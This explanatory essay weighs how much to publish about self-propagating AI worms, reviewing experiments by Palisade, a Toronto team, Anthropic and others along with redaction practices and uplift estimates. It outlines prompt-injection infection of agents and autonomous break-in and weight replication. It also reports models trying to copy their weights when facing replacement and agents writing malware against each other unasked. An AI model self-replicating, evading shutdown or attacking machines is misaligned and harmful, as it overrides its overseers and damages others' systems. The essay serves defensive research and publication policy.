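# How to publish threat models of self-propagating AI without helping attackers

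## What is self-propagating AI, and why can describing it be risky?

Self-propagating AI is an AI agent, or malware driven by one, that installs working copies of itself on other machines without human help. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers at universities, non-profit groups and AI companies went from discussing the possibility to building examples on machines they controlled. They then had to decide how much of the method to publish. They write for people who defend networks, test AI models or make policy, but someone who wants to release self-propagating AI can read the same papers.

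### Worms, agents and open-weight models

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another without its author having to break into each machine separately. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, defines the related terms. A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens the security of software or hardware. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, a patch is the update that closes it, and the payload is the part of the malware that carries out the attacker's ultimate aim, such as encrypting the victim's files. Many early worms arrived as email attachments and spread to the contacts in a victim's address book only after the victim opened the attachment. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two worms that caused havoc in 2017, spread without any action by the victim. Both used exploits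 that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group known as the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April.

A worm like WannaCry carries a fixed set of exploits chosen before its release. A short list of patches can therefore stop it, provided people install them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues note in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) that the patch for the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya had been out for months before either worm struck.

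A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces more of it. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are stored as a file. To turn a model into an agent, developers add a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness passes the model a task, runs the command the model writes, returns the result as new text, and repeats until the task succeeds or fails. An agent that copies itself has to move all of this. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety group Palisade Research, lists three components: the weights, the harness and the prompt, meaning the written instructions. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* put the weight file in Palisade's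 experiment at about 119 gigabytes, and a transfer of that size would probably stand out on a monitored network.

The best-known models run on their developers' servers, where the company can refuse a request, slow a user down or close an account. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no company can switch it off. The worm that Guan and colleagues built runs an open-weight model on the machines it has taken over, so no AI company can refuse its requests or limit its use. The largest models need a data centre, where someone can shut them down, but the worm's model is small enough for a single graphics processor. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, contrasts the largest models, some of which may exceed 5 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), with open-weight models of a few billion.

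Guan and colleagues describe the change from older worms to AI-driven ones as a move from encoded logic to generated logic. A worm with encoded logic follows steps its author wrote in advance, and it fails when a machine differs from what the author assumed. With generated logic, the model examines the machine it has reached, proposes a way in, reads the outcome and revises the plan. If defenders close one hole, the worm can look for another. It can also exploit flaws made public after the model's training ended. In the Toronto-led team's tests, the worm exploited three such flaws after reading the public security advisories about them.

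Self-propagating AI is easy to confuse with older worms that changed their own code after release, such as Conficker. Unlike them, it can work out an attack on a machine its author never considered. It is also easy to confuse with the "AI-enabled worms" in the GovAI report, which are conventional worms that people use AI to write. Halstead and Righetti leave out worms that can rework their own code as agents once released, so their report is relevant to self-propagating AI mainly for its method, a careful way of reasoning about who would build a worm and what harm would follow.

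### Two dangers

Someone may release an AI worm on purpose, or an AI agent may copy itself without being told to. Air and colleagues treat these as separate threats, and the quality of the evidence for them differs greatly.

Halstead and Righetti report that from 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then made major attacks too difficult for most of these hackers, and states have carried out the recent ones. If that account is right, many people have the motive to launch such attacks but lack the skill, so anything that supplies the skill deserves attention.

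The other danger is that an agent might copy itself without a criminal directing it, either because copying helps with its task or because it is about to be replaced. In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described a version of this called "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air and colleagues distinguish capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries at all. Their experiment measured only capability, since they told the models to replicate. For propensity, they cite earlier tests. In one set, more than half of the language models tried to replicate under operational pressure. In another, some leading models tried to copy their weights to an outside server after being told that they would be replaced.

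ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a simulated test on a virtual machine in which each agent had to convert a system from Python into another programming language. None knew that the others existed. When the agents detected conflicting activity, they wrote self-replicating malware against one another within four hours, although their task didn't require it. Writing a self-replicating program falls short of an AI copying its own weights, which the task didn't require either.

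Experts disagree about whether rogue AI or criminal use of AI is the greater worry. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned in remarks quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that the world is close to the point where no one could shut down a rogue AI. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant who spoke to Live Science, thought it more realistic to expect criminals to use agents to speed up familiar attacks. AI companies' rules have moved away from the first view, and perhaps towards the second. Air and colleagues record that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards in its safety policy but had removed that trigger by 2026, while OpenAI moved it into a research category that no longer holds up releases.

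The two dangers raise different concerns for someone deciding what to publish. A paper can help a human attacker if it contains something the attacker lacks. The danger from a rogue agent depends mainly on what the model can already do, although a worm that reads security advisories as it runs suggests that AI readers matter too.

AI models have quickly become better at self-replication. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks they built for the UK's AI Security Institute. They found that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but could do many of the component tasks. In May 2026 Palisade reported that a Claude model released that February fully succeeded in 81% of runs, excluding refusals, compared with 6% for one released nine months earlier. Both were copying an open-weight model onto deliberately vulnerable machines.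 The latest public measurements date from 12 October 2026. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report for Anthropic that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can complete many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. A larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence, and in a simulated network it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. At their historical rate of improvement, small models would match it by the end of 2026, though the copies would spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. The targets in the network test had no login protection, so the results are an upper bound. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the Anthropic team's caveat: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

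### Threat models, risk models and proofs of concept

A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps and under what conditions. A risk model also estimates how likely and how large the harm is. Usage varies, as Halstead and Righetti note in their introduction. They use "threat model" much as they use "risk model", for an account of how a capability could lead to damage and how large and probable that damage is. Cybersecurity professionals usually use the term more narrowly, for the adversaries, attack paths and defences that matter for a given target.

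The GovAI risk model would help an attacker less than a threat model in the cybersecurity sense. Much of it consists of categories and quantities. It sorts attackers into five levels, from hobbyists with a few days and up to $1,000 to states that can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. It defines the crucial tool, an "elite exploit", by what the tool does: it needs no click from the victim, runs the attacker's code remotely, gains high privileges, and works against more than ten million systems. The model then estimates how many attackers could make one, how many would release a worm with it, and what the damage would cost. None of this helps a reader write an exploit. A cybersecurity threat model for a particular hospital's network, by contrast, would list the ways into that network, so the hospital would be foolish to post it online.

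A proof of concept is a working demonstration built to show that a threat is possible. It contains the most usable detail because it has to run, but its builders can still limit what it does. Guan and colleagues gave their worm no means of covering its tracks because they judged that stealth would make it more dangerous without making the threat more credible. They also kept the worm separate from the paper. A paper can report what a demonstration achieved, and under what conditions, while the code stays in a locked repository, so researchers can decide separately whether to publish the paper and whether to release the code.

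### When true information does harm

How much a publication matters to an attacker depends on its uplift, which is the increase in someone's ability to cause harm compared with what they could do without it. A page that teaches an expert nothing may save a novice months, while one that repeats a standard textbook may help neither. Halstead and Righetti give an example of a precise uplift claim, though it concerns access to an AI model rather than to a paper. In their example, a hypothetical study finds that access lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full-time for three months, develop an elite exploit. This specifies who receives the help, what they can now do, how long it takes them and how many succeed. Claims that a redacted paper offers "little uplift" are seldom this specific.

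Research is dual-use when its results can be used both to protect and to harm. Work on AI worms is an especially direct case because, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, the methods needed to show that the threat is real could also help someone build or improve malware.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the general concept of an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. A general idea can be dangerous even without data, because a well-prepared reader who learns that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest.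 Sometimes demonstrating that something is possible makes others more likely to try to repeat it. Drawing attention to published facts can also add risk, because an attacker has countless ways of doing harm to choose from and any hint about the potent ones shortens the search.

These distinctions show the limits of redaction for self-propagating AI. Authors can leave out data such as source code and configuration files. But the finding that a worm can run its own model on stolen computing power is an idea, and publishing the abstract reveals it. Press coverage then draws attention to it, whatever the paper omits.

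Bostrom observes that the better defenders concentrate on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. Even a risk model with no technical detail can help attackers if it identifies the one step that holds them back. Secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden information is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom catalogued ways information can harm but explicitly left open how common or serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits, so an author can't use his typology alone to decide whether to publish.

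### The dilemma

Readers may ignore a vague warning about self-propagating AI, but the detail that would make it convincing may also help attackers. The reception of Anthropic's October research illustrates the first risk. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own testing software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had been told to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The experiment "was engineered to succeed", he wrote in a post that Nolan quotes, and even so it had failed to demonstrate what its headline claimed. Palisade met similar doubts in May, when the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared many of its test environments to "soft jelly" in comments that Futurism repeats.

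These objections are fair. The obvious way to address them is to rerun the test on well-defended machines, with less help from the researchers, and to document it fully enough for others to check. But a worm that succeeds under those conditions is much closer to one that would succeed outside the laboratory, and full documentation is closer to instructions for building it.

Publishing too little can also cause problems. Halstead and Righetti argue that without published threat models, AI developers struggle to design meaningful tests or judge which safeguards are proportionate, at a time when California and New York require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A company that scores its model on a hacking test learns little if nobody has explained how a model with that score could cause harm.

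Guan and colleagues write, before their introduction, that they wanted evidence "credible enough to support scientific scrutiny" while withholding what would materially help an attacker. Whether a paper can do both depends on how much defenders and attackers need the same details. If defenders mostly need a test network and attackers mostly need the code, authors can release the network and withhold the code. It is harder to decide what to do with details that both groups need.

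## What have researchers published about it, and what did they hold back?

Researchers who build self-propagating systems have no shared standard for how much to publish. Some have posted working code, while the Toronto-led team withheld even the name of the model that drives its worm. Their experiments also differ in difficulty, from machines with no logins to a mock company network, and a team that runs an easier test has less to withhold.

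### Worms made of text

An early and much-cited demonstration came in 2024, when Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi wrote a prompt that spread between AI email assistants. An assistant that read the prompt would repeat it in the messages it sent, and other assistants would then read it in turn. The final version of their paper, *Here Comes the AI Worm*, appeared in 2025, and later authors call the worm Morris II or RAGworm. Morris II is a forerunner of self-propagating AI but falls outside the strict definition, because only text moved between machines and every assistant it reached already had its own language model. Guan and colleagues classify it in much the same way, because the model in such an attack is mainly the victim and the means of transport, and plans no break-ins.

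Two years later Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, complained that the Morris II experiments had taken place in "toy sandboxes" with simplified email assistants. They instead attacked OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer, with permission to run commands, handle files and communicate with other agents on messaging platforms. By the project's own count, it had more than 40,000 active installations. In the attack, a single message leads an agent to rewrite its own configuration. The agent then carries out the attacker's instructions each time it restarts and passes the infection to other agents it encounters.

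Zhang and colleagues tried three routes of infection and three kinds of harmful instruction against agents running on five different language models. They ran 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination, and the attack succeeded in 63% of them. In further tests, the infection travelled up to five hops from the first agent but tended to die out because the models garbled the text as they passed it on. The team used the unmodified product but kept every experiment on isolated private networks.

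Zhang and colleagues named OpenClaw, described the stages of the attack, and posted a minimal implementation along with the materials others would need to reproduce the results. OpenClaw already had a sandbox setting, which limits what an agent can do on its owner's computer, and it stopped the attack completely in the tests. But none of the public configurations they examined had the controls switched on that would break the cycle of infection. Because the product is named, anyone who runs OpenClaw can act on that finding the same day, but attackers also learn that most installations are probably undefended. The posted code is harder to justify, since owners don't need it to change a setting. It mainly helps researchers who want to check or extend the work.

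*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, a paper of May 2026, by contrast anonymised the products it covered. Anonymity gives developers time to fix a flaw before attackers know where to look, but it also keeps users from knowing whether they are at risk. It may also hide less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues adapted their attack to a second, independently developed agent program, Hermes Agent, and achieved comparable infection rates. They concluded that the weakness comes from a design that many such programs share. If they are right, a reader who knows that one unnamed agent program has the flaw can guess that the well-known ones have it too.

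### Models that copy themselves

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether an AI system could start a working copy of its own model without human help. International statements on AI safety often list self-replication among a few red lines that no system should cross. The group's first paper reported that two open-weight models could do this, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B in 90%. In 2025 Xudong Pan and colleagues extended the work to 32 AI systems and reported that 11 of them could replicate.

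*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a response written a few weeks after the first Fudan paper, points to gaps in those statistics and describes what the models did as making running copies of themselves on a separate filesystem. Copying files to a place the experimenters prepared falls far short of spreading across other people's computers. Guan and colleagues note that such studies do not test whether an AI can break into a varied set of machines and spread from them. The response nevertheless argues that if even weak models can replicate, tightly controlled experiments on models of varying ability could teach a good deal about how a model might copy itself out of its developer's control.

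In May 2026, Palisade Research published experiments that added a break-in. An agent had to get into a remote computer, install the necessary software, copy the weights across and start a replica, which then attacked the next target. The researchers had planted security flaws of four familiar types on the machines. The best Claude model succeeded in 81% of attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a Qwen model with only 27 billion parameters each succeeded in 33%.

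Palisade also chose to be almost fully open. Coverage that month reported that it had published its complete source code and transcripts of what the models wrote and did in its experiments, so outsiders could check the results directly. Jamieson O'Reilly, whose "soft jelly" remark Futurism repeated, made the best-known criticism but did not dispute the results. He thought the research had value but expected the outcome to look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. The weakness of the targets is also part of the case for releasing the code, because software that succeeds against planted flaws is less useful to an attacker than software that succeeds against a defended network. A capable reader could still adapt it.

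### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues used a network more like a real company's, and they held back far more. Their paper, released in June 2026, describes an invented company called FakeCorp with 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. The researchers gave each machine at least one weakness found in real companies, such as out-of-date software or a default password. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm from a single machine and left it alone for seven days.

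On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and installed a running copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chains ran to seven generations of copies. The worm was slower than older worms, taking about five days to reach half the network, because the model had to reason at length about every target. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. The others usually failed because the model chose a sensible approach but wrote faulty code. The worm still spread because other copies kept retrying machines where earlier attempts had failed.

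Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. The researchers could no longer rely on its logs, so they also probed each machine independently to confirm that it was running a copy. Because the worm might also alter any safeguard within its reach, Guan and colleagues put the containment barriers in the software underneath the virtual machines.

The network was still easier than a real one. No machine ran antivirus or other active defences, every machine could reach every other, and all of them had flaws. Guan and colleagues say their results describe how well the worm reasons about individual weaknesses, and do not show that it could find rare targets on a well-defended network or evade people watching for it. In the main runs, the worm used a shared pool of processors instead of running its language model on captured machines, because the team had only 30 processors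 and wanted to run several copies of FakeCorp at once. The team separately tested whether the worm could set up its own model on a captured machine, and it completed the whole process in 22 of 32 attempts.

The team deliberately left out some features for safety. Besides having no means of covering its tracks, the worm lacks encrypted communication, code that changes its appearance to avoid recognition, and features that make malware hard to remove. It therefore leaves consistent traces that a monitoring system could look for. Guan and colleagues admit that these traces result from the omissions, and that a real attacker's worm might not leave them. The omissions made the research safer but less useful to defenders, because a company that tuned its alarms to the Toronto worm could miss a stealthier one.

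The team then edited the paper before release. It withheld the source code, the agents' configuration files and the experimental data, and it removed three kinds of material from the text:

- parts of the method, including much of the structure that guides the worm's reasoning;
- details of the harness, such as the tools available to the model;
- particulars of the experiments that readers do not need, such as the names of machines.

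Guan and colleagues also withheld the identity of the AI model, according to the project's FAQ. For each detail, they considered how much removing it would hinder other researchers' understanding of the threat. They redacted the harness heavily, which is consistent with their argument that a good harness, more than a powerful model, made the worm possible. The public version keeps the general architecture, the success rates for each stage and an analysis of why attempts failed, which is enough to follow what happened but not to repeat it.

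Before publishing, the team sought advice from several offices at the University of Toronto and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. The advice influenced containment, manuscript review, access plans and the decision about what to publish. The published answers describe the government bodies as national science, security and defence authorities but do not name them. Part of the government was already linked to the work, because one of the project's grants came from a programme run in partnership with Defence Research and Development Canada. The team also invited other governments to get in touch. Guan and colleagues found that the institutional processes this kind of research needs did not yet exist, so they had to improvise. They call for common standards on redaction and access for future teams.

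The team's main reason for publishing was that others, including criminal and state hackers, are probably doing similar research, so staying silent would be unethical. This is a good argument for announcing the finding, but it helps less in deciding how much of the method to print. Redaction delays hostile groups only briefly if they are close behind, and printing the method could help them catch up if they are not. The team's compromise makes most sense if some attackers would want such a worm but could not design the harness themselves.

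Guan and colleagues said they would release the test network as open-source software and document their containment methods when the paper, still under peer review in June 2026, was formally published. They also said that qualified researchers would be able to apply for the worm itself, for defensive work only, after vetting and under a usage agreement. The vetting process did not yet exist in June, so outside researchers had a detailed account of the worm but no established way to examine it. The paper and the published answers both say the team and the university were still working to establish the process, and the answers give no opening date or criteria for deciding who is qualified.

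### Anthropic's television boxes

In October, Zhou and Freeman examined whether self-replicating AI needs powerful computers, testing different parts of the problem in separate experiments. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, Nolan reports, so none could have held the model alone. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a hundred-word answer would take between five and six minutes.

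In the experiment closest to a worm, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, instead of using television boxes. They placed the worm on one computer and told it to spread. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and no other open-weight model they tried completed the full cycle.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two caveats in Anthropic's post besides the missing login protection. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to hold it, and the researchers called their forecast for the end of 2026 a rough estimate. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to harden systems against such replicators and prepare for a world in which they are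 "here to stay".

Critics replied within a day. Gregory Kurtzer argued that Anthropic had engineered the experiment to succeed and that it showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, read the post more sympathetically, as a reminder to watch for when models cross a capability threshold.

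Much of Kurtzer's case is sound. A worm's entry through an open connection doesn't show that it can break in. The machines that received the copies did not run the model making the decisions, so a strict reader could deny that the AI copied itself. And no single experiment had a small model take over a television box, run there and move on to the next. The warning about smart ovens combines results from different tests with a forecast. But Anthropic had presented it as a forecast, saying that small models "may be months away" from this ability. The experiments give that claim some support because they show that each part works under favourable conditions. How soon the parts will work together on real devices depends mostly on the trend in small models, which Kurtzer's objections to the test don't address.

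### Safer to publish, easier to dismiss

Critics have made similar complaints about this research from Morris II to Anthropic's study, and each complaint gives the next team a reason to build something closer to a working attack. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers moved their demonstrations from simplified email assistants to a product with tens of thousands of users and a mock company with dozens of machines.

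Researchers can answer some of the doubts without adding to the danger. For practical reasons, Anthropic and the Toronto team both ran the worm's reasoning on computers outside the machines under attack. The Toronto team then tested the step this left out separately and reported how often it worked. Reporting the success rate addresses sceptics' doubts about that step but gives attackers little help in reproducing it.

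Other doubts are more dangerous to settle. To answer O'Reilly's objection about monitoring, a team would need a worm that succeeds while security staff are watching, and the obvious way to build one is to add the stealth that Guan and colleagues left out. The objection applies to their worm as well as to Palisade's, since neither has faced active defences. A team that declines to run such a test has to accept that some readers will remain unconvinced.

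The four projects of 2026 with the fullest public record compare as follows.

| Project | Main result | What made the test easier | What the team published or held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorm (Zhang and colleagues) | 63% success in 2,250 trials on OpenClaw agents | Default settings, with the sandbox off | Named the product and posted a minimal implementation |
| Palisade Research (Air and colleagues) | Best model replicated in 81% of runs | Planted flaws of four familiar types | Reportedly released its full source code and transcripts |
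| Toronto worm (Guan and colleagues) | Spread to 61.8% of 33 machines on average, over 15 runs | A flaw on every machine and no active defences | Withheld the code, the model's name and much of the harness; consulted university offices and the Canadian government; planned vetted access |
| Anthropic study (Zhou and Freeman) | Reached all eight imitation devices in four of five trials | No login, and the directing model on a separate server | Named the models and devices it used and stated the limits of the tests |

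## Which details would help an attacker?

A detail in a paper on self-propagating AI adds to the danger only if it lets someone do what they could not do before. That person or group must be willing to release a worm, lack only that detail, and be unlikely to get it soon from another source. Withholding the detail can hinder honest researchers, but authors have good reason to do so when many groups fit this description. When none do, withholding it has no benefit. This test of marginal uplift is hard to apply because authors have to guess at the skills of potential attackers.

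### The missing piece

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. Each piece helps an attacker less when many others are still missing. The hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to reveal, because it saves the attacker the most work. It may be a practical skill that scientists seldom write down rather than an experimental result. Lewis and colleagues judge each piece against what is already widely available. By that standard, the flaws on the Toronto team's test machines, such as out-of-date software and default passwords, were unremarkable because hackers already know about them.

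The hazard also depends on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that authors can share an easily discovered fact widely if the likely attackers are a few highly skilled groups, because those groups probably know it or will soon find it. But publicising the same fact can be risky if the attackers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have found it on their own.

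Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it, a range that *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) calls the "Goldilocks zone." Who falls in this zone depends on what is released. Code mainly helps less skilled attackers, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. A deep insight helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, and a trained model's weights help people who can't afford to train their own. Authors therefore have to consider separately who each part of a release would help. For self-propagating AI, the weights hardly matter because the worms already run on models that anyone can download, so the difficult decisions concern the code and the design of the harness.

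Advice to defenders needs the same scrutiny. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge, for example by studying a detection system to evade it. The Toronto paper lists the traces its worm leaves on a network. Defenders can look for these traces, but someone building another worm would also know to hide them.

### Estimating the harm

A short formula combines the conditions:

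expected harm = n × (1 − r) × s × L

Here n is the number of groups that are willing to attack and lack only this detail. The chance that such a group would get the detail without the paper is r, so 1 − r is the chance that the group needs the paper to get it. A group that has the detail succeeds with probability s, and L is the loss from one successful attack. s varies a great deal between fields. Lewis and colleagues observe that only something like a state could build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program.

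This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on r. Suppose 200 groups lack only the detail, each would have a 0.5% chance of success with it (s = 0.005), and a successful worm would cause $1 billion in damage. Suppose also that printing the detail would help defenders prevent $300 million in damage.

| Chance of getting the detail anyway (r) | Groups that depend on the paper | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
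|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | $100 million | $200 million |
| 0.7 | 60 | $300 million | zero |
| 0.2 | 160 | $800 million | −$500 million |

The authors should publish the detail at r = 0.9 but not at r = 0.2, even though the detail, the attackers and the benefit are the same in both cases. An author who thinks these two values are equally likely should expect $450 million of harm from publishing and withhold the detail. Withholding also leaves the author free to publish later, whereas publication can't be undone.

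The harm from publishing a detail should be weighed against only the benefit that detail adds. If a redacted paper would already give defenders $250 million of the $300 million benefit, publishing the detail adds only $50 million, and the harm exceeds that even at r = 0.9. Authors who weigh the value of their whole paper against the danger of one component will publish too much.

The formula is also crude because it adds up the damage from every attack, although many of a second worm's targets would already be wrecked or repaired. Halstead and Righetti avoid this problem in their own model by estimating only the damage from the first major worm. With the invented numbers and r = 0.2, if the groups succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 55%. Counting only the first worm's damage therefore lowers expected harm from $800 million to about $550 million, which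 is still too high to justify publication.

A group that lacks five pieces doesn't count towards n, so a paper that supplies one of the five scores zero. If other papers supply the remaining four next year, that score will have understated the risk. Lewis and colleagues recommend judging a hazard on the day of publication and also forecasting how it will change, for instance because a necessary technique is about to become much cheaper.

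### What counts as getting it anyway

Authors who want to publish have an incentive to believe that r is high. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish several ways an attacker might obtain unpublished knowledge. Authors should account for the chance that attackers will discover it themselves or hear it from other attackers, but they should ignore the chance that another researcher will publish it. They should ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise every team could excuse its own release by pointing to another team's.

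In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, fearing people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. They showed that people with modest resources could rebuild the model, but by Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, OpenAI would have been wrong to release its model merely because such students might release theirs.

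Shevlane and Dafoe also say authors should disregard the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature. This goes too far, because nobody can withdraw what is already in print, and Lewis and colleagues are right to measure only the hazard a paper adds to it. The rule makes more sense for papers that other researchers have yet to publish, because those researchers can still decide not to. It also guards against a series of papers that each add a little but together add a lot.

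The Toronto team's main reason for publishing passes this test because it concerned what hostile hackers could discover for themselves. But hackers who can do that are the least likely to need help. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against focusing on the most capable actors and forgetting the larger number with less talent and computing power. A state might have r close to 1 while a small criminal group has r close to 0, so authors should estimate r separately for each type of attacker.

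### Exploits or the harness?

Researchers disagree about which component of an attack is hardest to obtain. Halstead and Righetti divide the work of making a conventional, data-damaging worm into developing an elite exploit and everything else, and conclude that the exploit is much harder. US government analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on the exploit behind WannaCry. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for an elite exploit, whereas a destructive payload comparable to WannaCry's now sells for about $1,000.

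With the Forecasting Research Institute, they also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-one people answered in the summer of 2025 and 17 in a second round that winter, of whom only four were cybersecurity experts. The median superforecaster gave a team of ten experienced hackers with a year a 25% chance of developing an elite exploit and a 50% chance of managing the other steps. The median expert gave 1% and 5%. Despite their different estimates, both groups considered the exploit harder than the other steps.

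Respondents also estimated the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits within three months. The median estimate was 41% among experts and 15% among superforecasters, each at least three times the same group's estimate without the AI advance. These figures are rough indications at best, since the researchers surveyed few people and chose them partly because they were easy to reach.

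Some of the history suggests the other steps are hard too. After the exploit behind WannaCry leaked, states built major worms with it but lone hackers did not. Halstead and Righetti infer that even an attacker with an elite exploit may struggle to finish the other steps before most people install the patch.

Guan and colleagues write that "harness design, not raw model capability, is the binding constraint" on what AI can do in an attack. In their view, a small open-weight model already reasons well enough but lacks the necessary knowledge, which a good harness supplies when needed. They argue that earlier tests underestimated such models by using only a simple harness. They also cite Incalmo, another research team's attack system, which succeeded in 37 of 40 test environments after its developers redesigned the framework around the model.

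Guan and colleagues' worm didn't need an elite exploit because it used known flaws and careless settings, which they say account for most real attacks. Halstead and Righetti's model leaves out adaptive worms, but they acknowledge that an adaptive worm, or one that combines many weaker exploits, might become feasible before AI can produce elite exploits. Each team could therefore be right about the worm it studied.

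The Toronto team's claim is still too strong. The harness may have been what made a small model dangerous, but the choice of model also matters. When the worm's attacks failed, it was usually because the model had written faulty code, and a better model would presumably write better code. In Palisade's tests, too, a newer Claude model did far better than an older one.

The two views lead to different redactions. If exploits are the hardest part, authors should withhold working exploits, details of unpatched flaws and any new method of finding flaws. They could publish a harness more safely, because most attackers would still have no way into well-protected machines. If the harness is the hardest part, authors can name old, publicly known flaws but should withhold the harness's design and code. Guan and colleagues took the second approach. By their own argument, however, they had less reason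 to hide the model's name, because an attacker who knows that a small open-weight model is enough can try several, although the name would save some time.

Palisade released code that targets planted flaws, so it gives nobody an elite exploit. But the code includes a working system for directing a model through break-ins and replication, which makes the release much more worrying if attackers' main obstacle is the harness rather than the exploits. An author who can't decide which is the main obstacle could withhold both and still report how often each stage of the attack succeeded.

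### How much would a delay help?

Redaction usually delays attackers, so its value depends on what defenders do before attackers find the missing piece. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to their first survey about a similar delay, for an AI model rather than a paper. In their scenario, a model capable of producing elite exploits would go, without restrictions, to four large software companies and three carefully vetted groups of bug hunters four months before anyone could download it.

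The median respondent in each group thought this would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed sharply about how much. Several doubted that four months would be long enough, because defenders have so many systems to protect and flaws to fix. Some argued that the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit.

Patching times give the doubters some support. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of patches for widely used software reach users' machines between two weeks and three months after release. Four months would usually be enough to install an existing patch, but would leave little time to find a flaw and write the patch first. Delaying publication of a harness design has another weakness, because no single patch stops a worm that can look for another way in. Defenders would have to spend the time on slower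 work, such as dividing their networks so that one captured machine can't reach all the others.

### When the reader is an AI

Authors have long relied on most readers being unable to fill the gaps in a redacted paper. A capable AI model can now attempt this for anyone who asks, which raises r. There seems to be no public test of whether models can restore what authors removed from a paper on AI worms, but software patches offer a close parallel. A patch shows what a company changed in its program but not how to attack the old version, so an attacker has to work backwards from the change.

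Halstead and Righetti report Anthropic's results on this task for Claude Mythos, a model it previewed in April 2026. Mythos produced demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recent flaws in the core of Windows, producing the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Attackers had historically needed days or weeks. Mythos was not available to the public at the time, but the Toronto worm's much smaller model also turned public security advisories into working attacks.

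Filling in the missing parts of a redacted paper should be harder than deriving an exploit from a patch, because a patch contains the exact change and authors can remove a component from a paper entirely. But in both cases a model can test its attempt and try again. Redaction is therefore likely to protect a worm's design for less time than it would protect a laboratory method, where each attempt takes days of work with physical materials.

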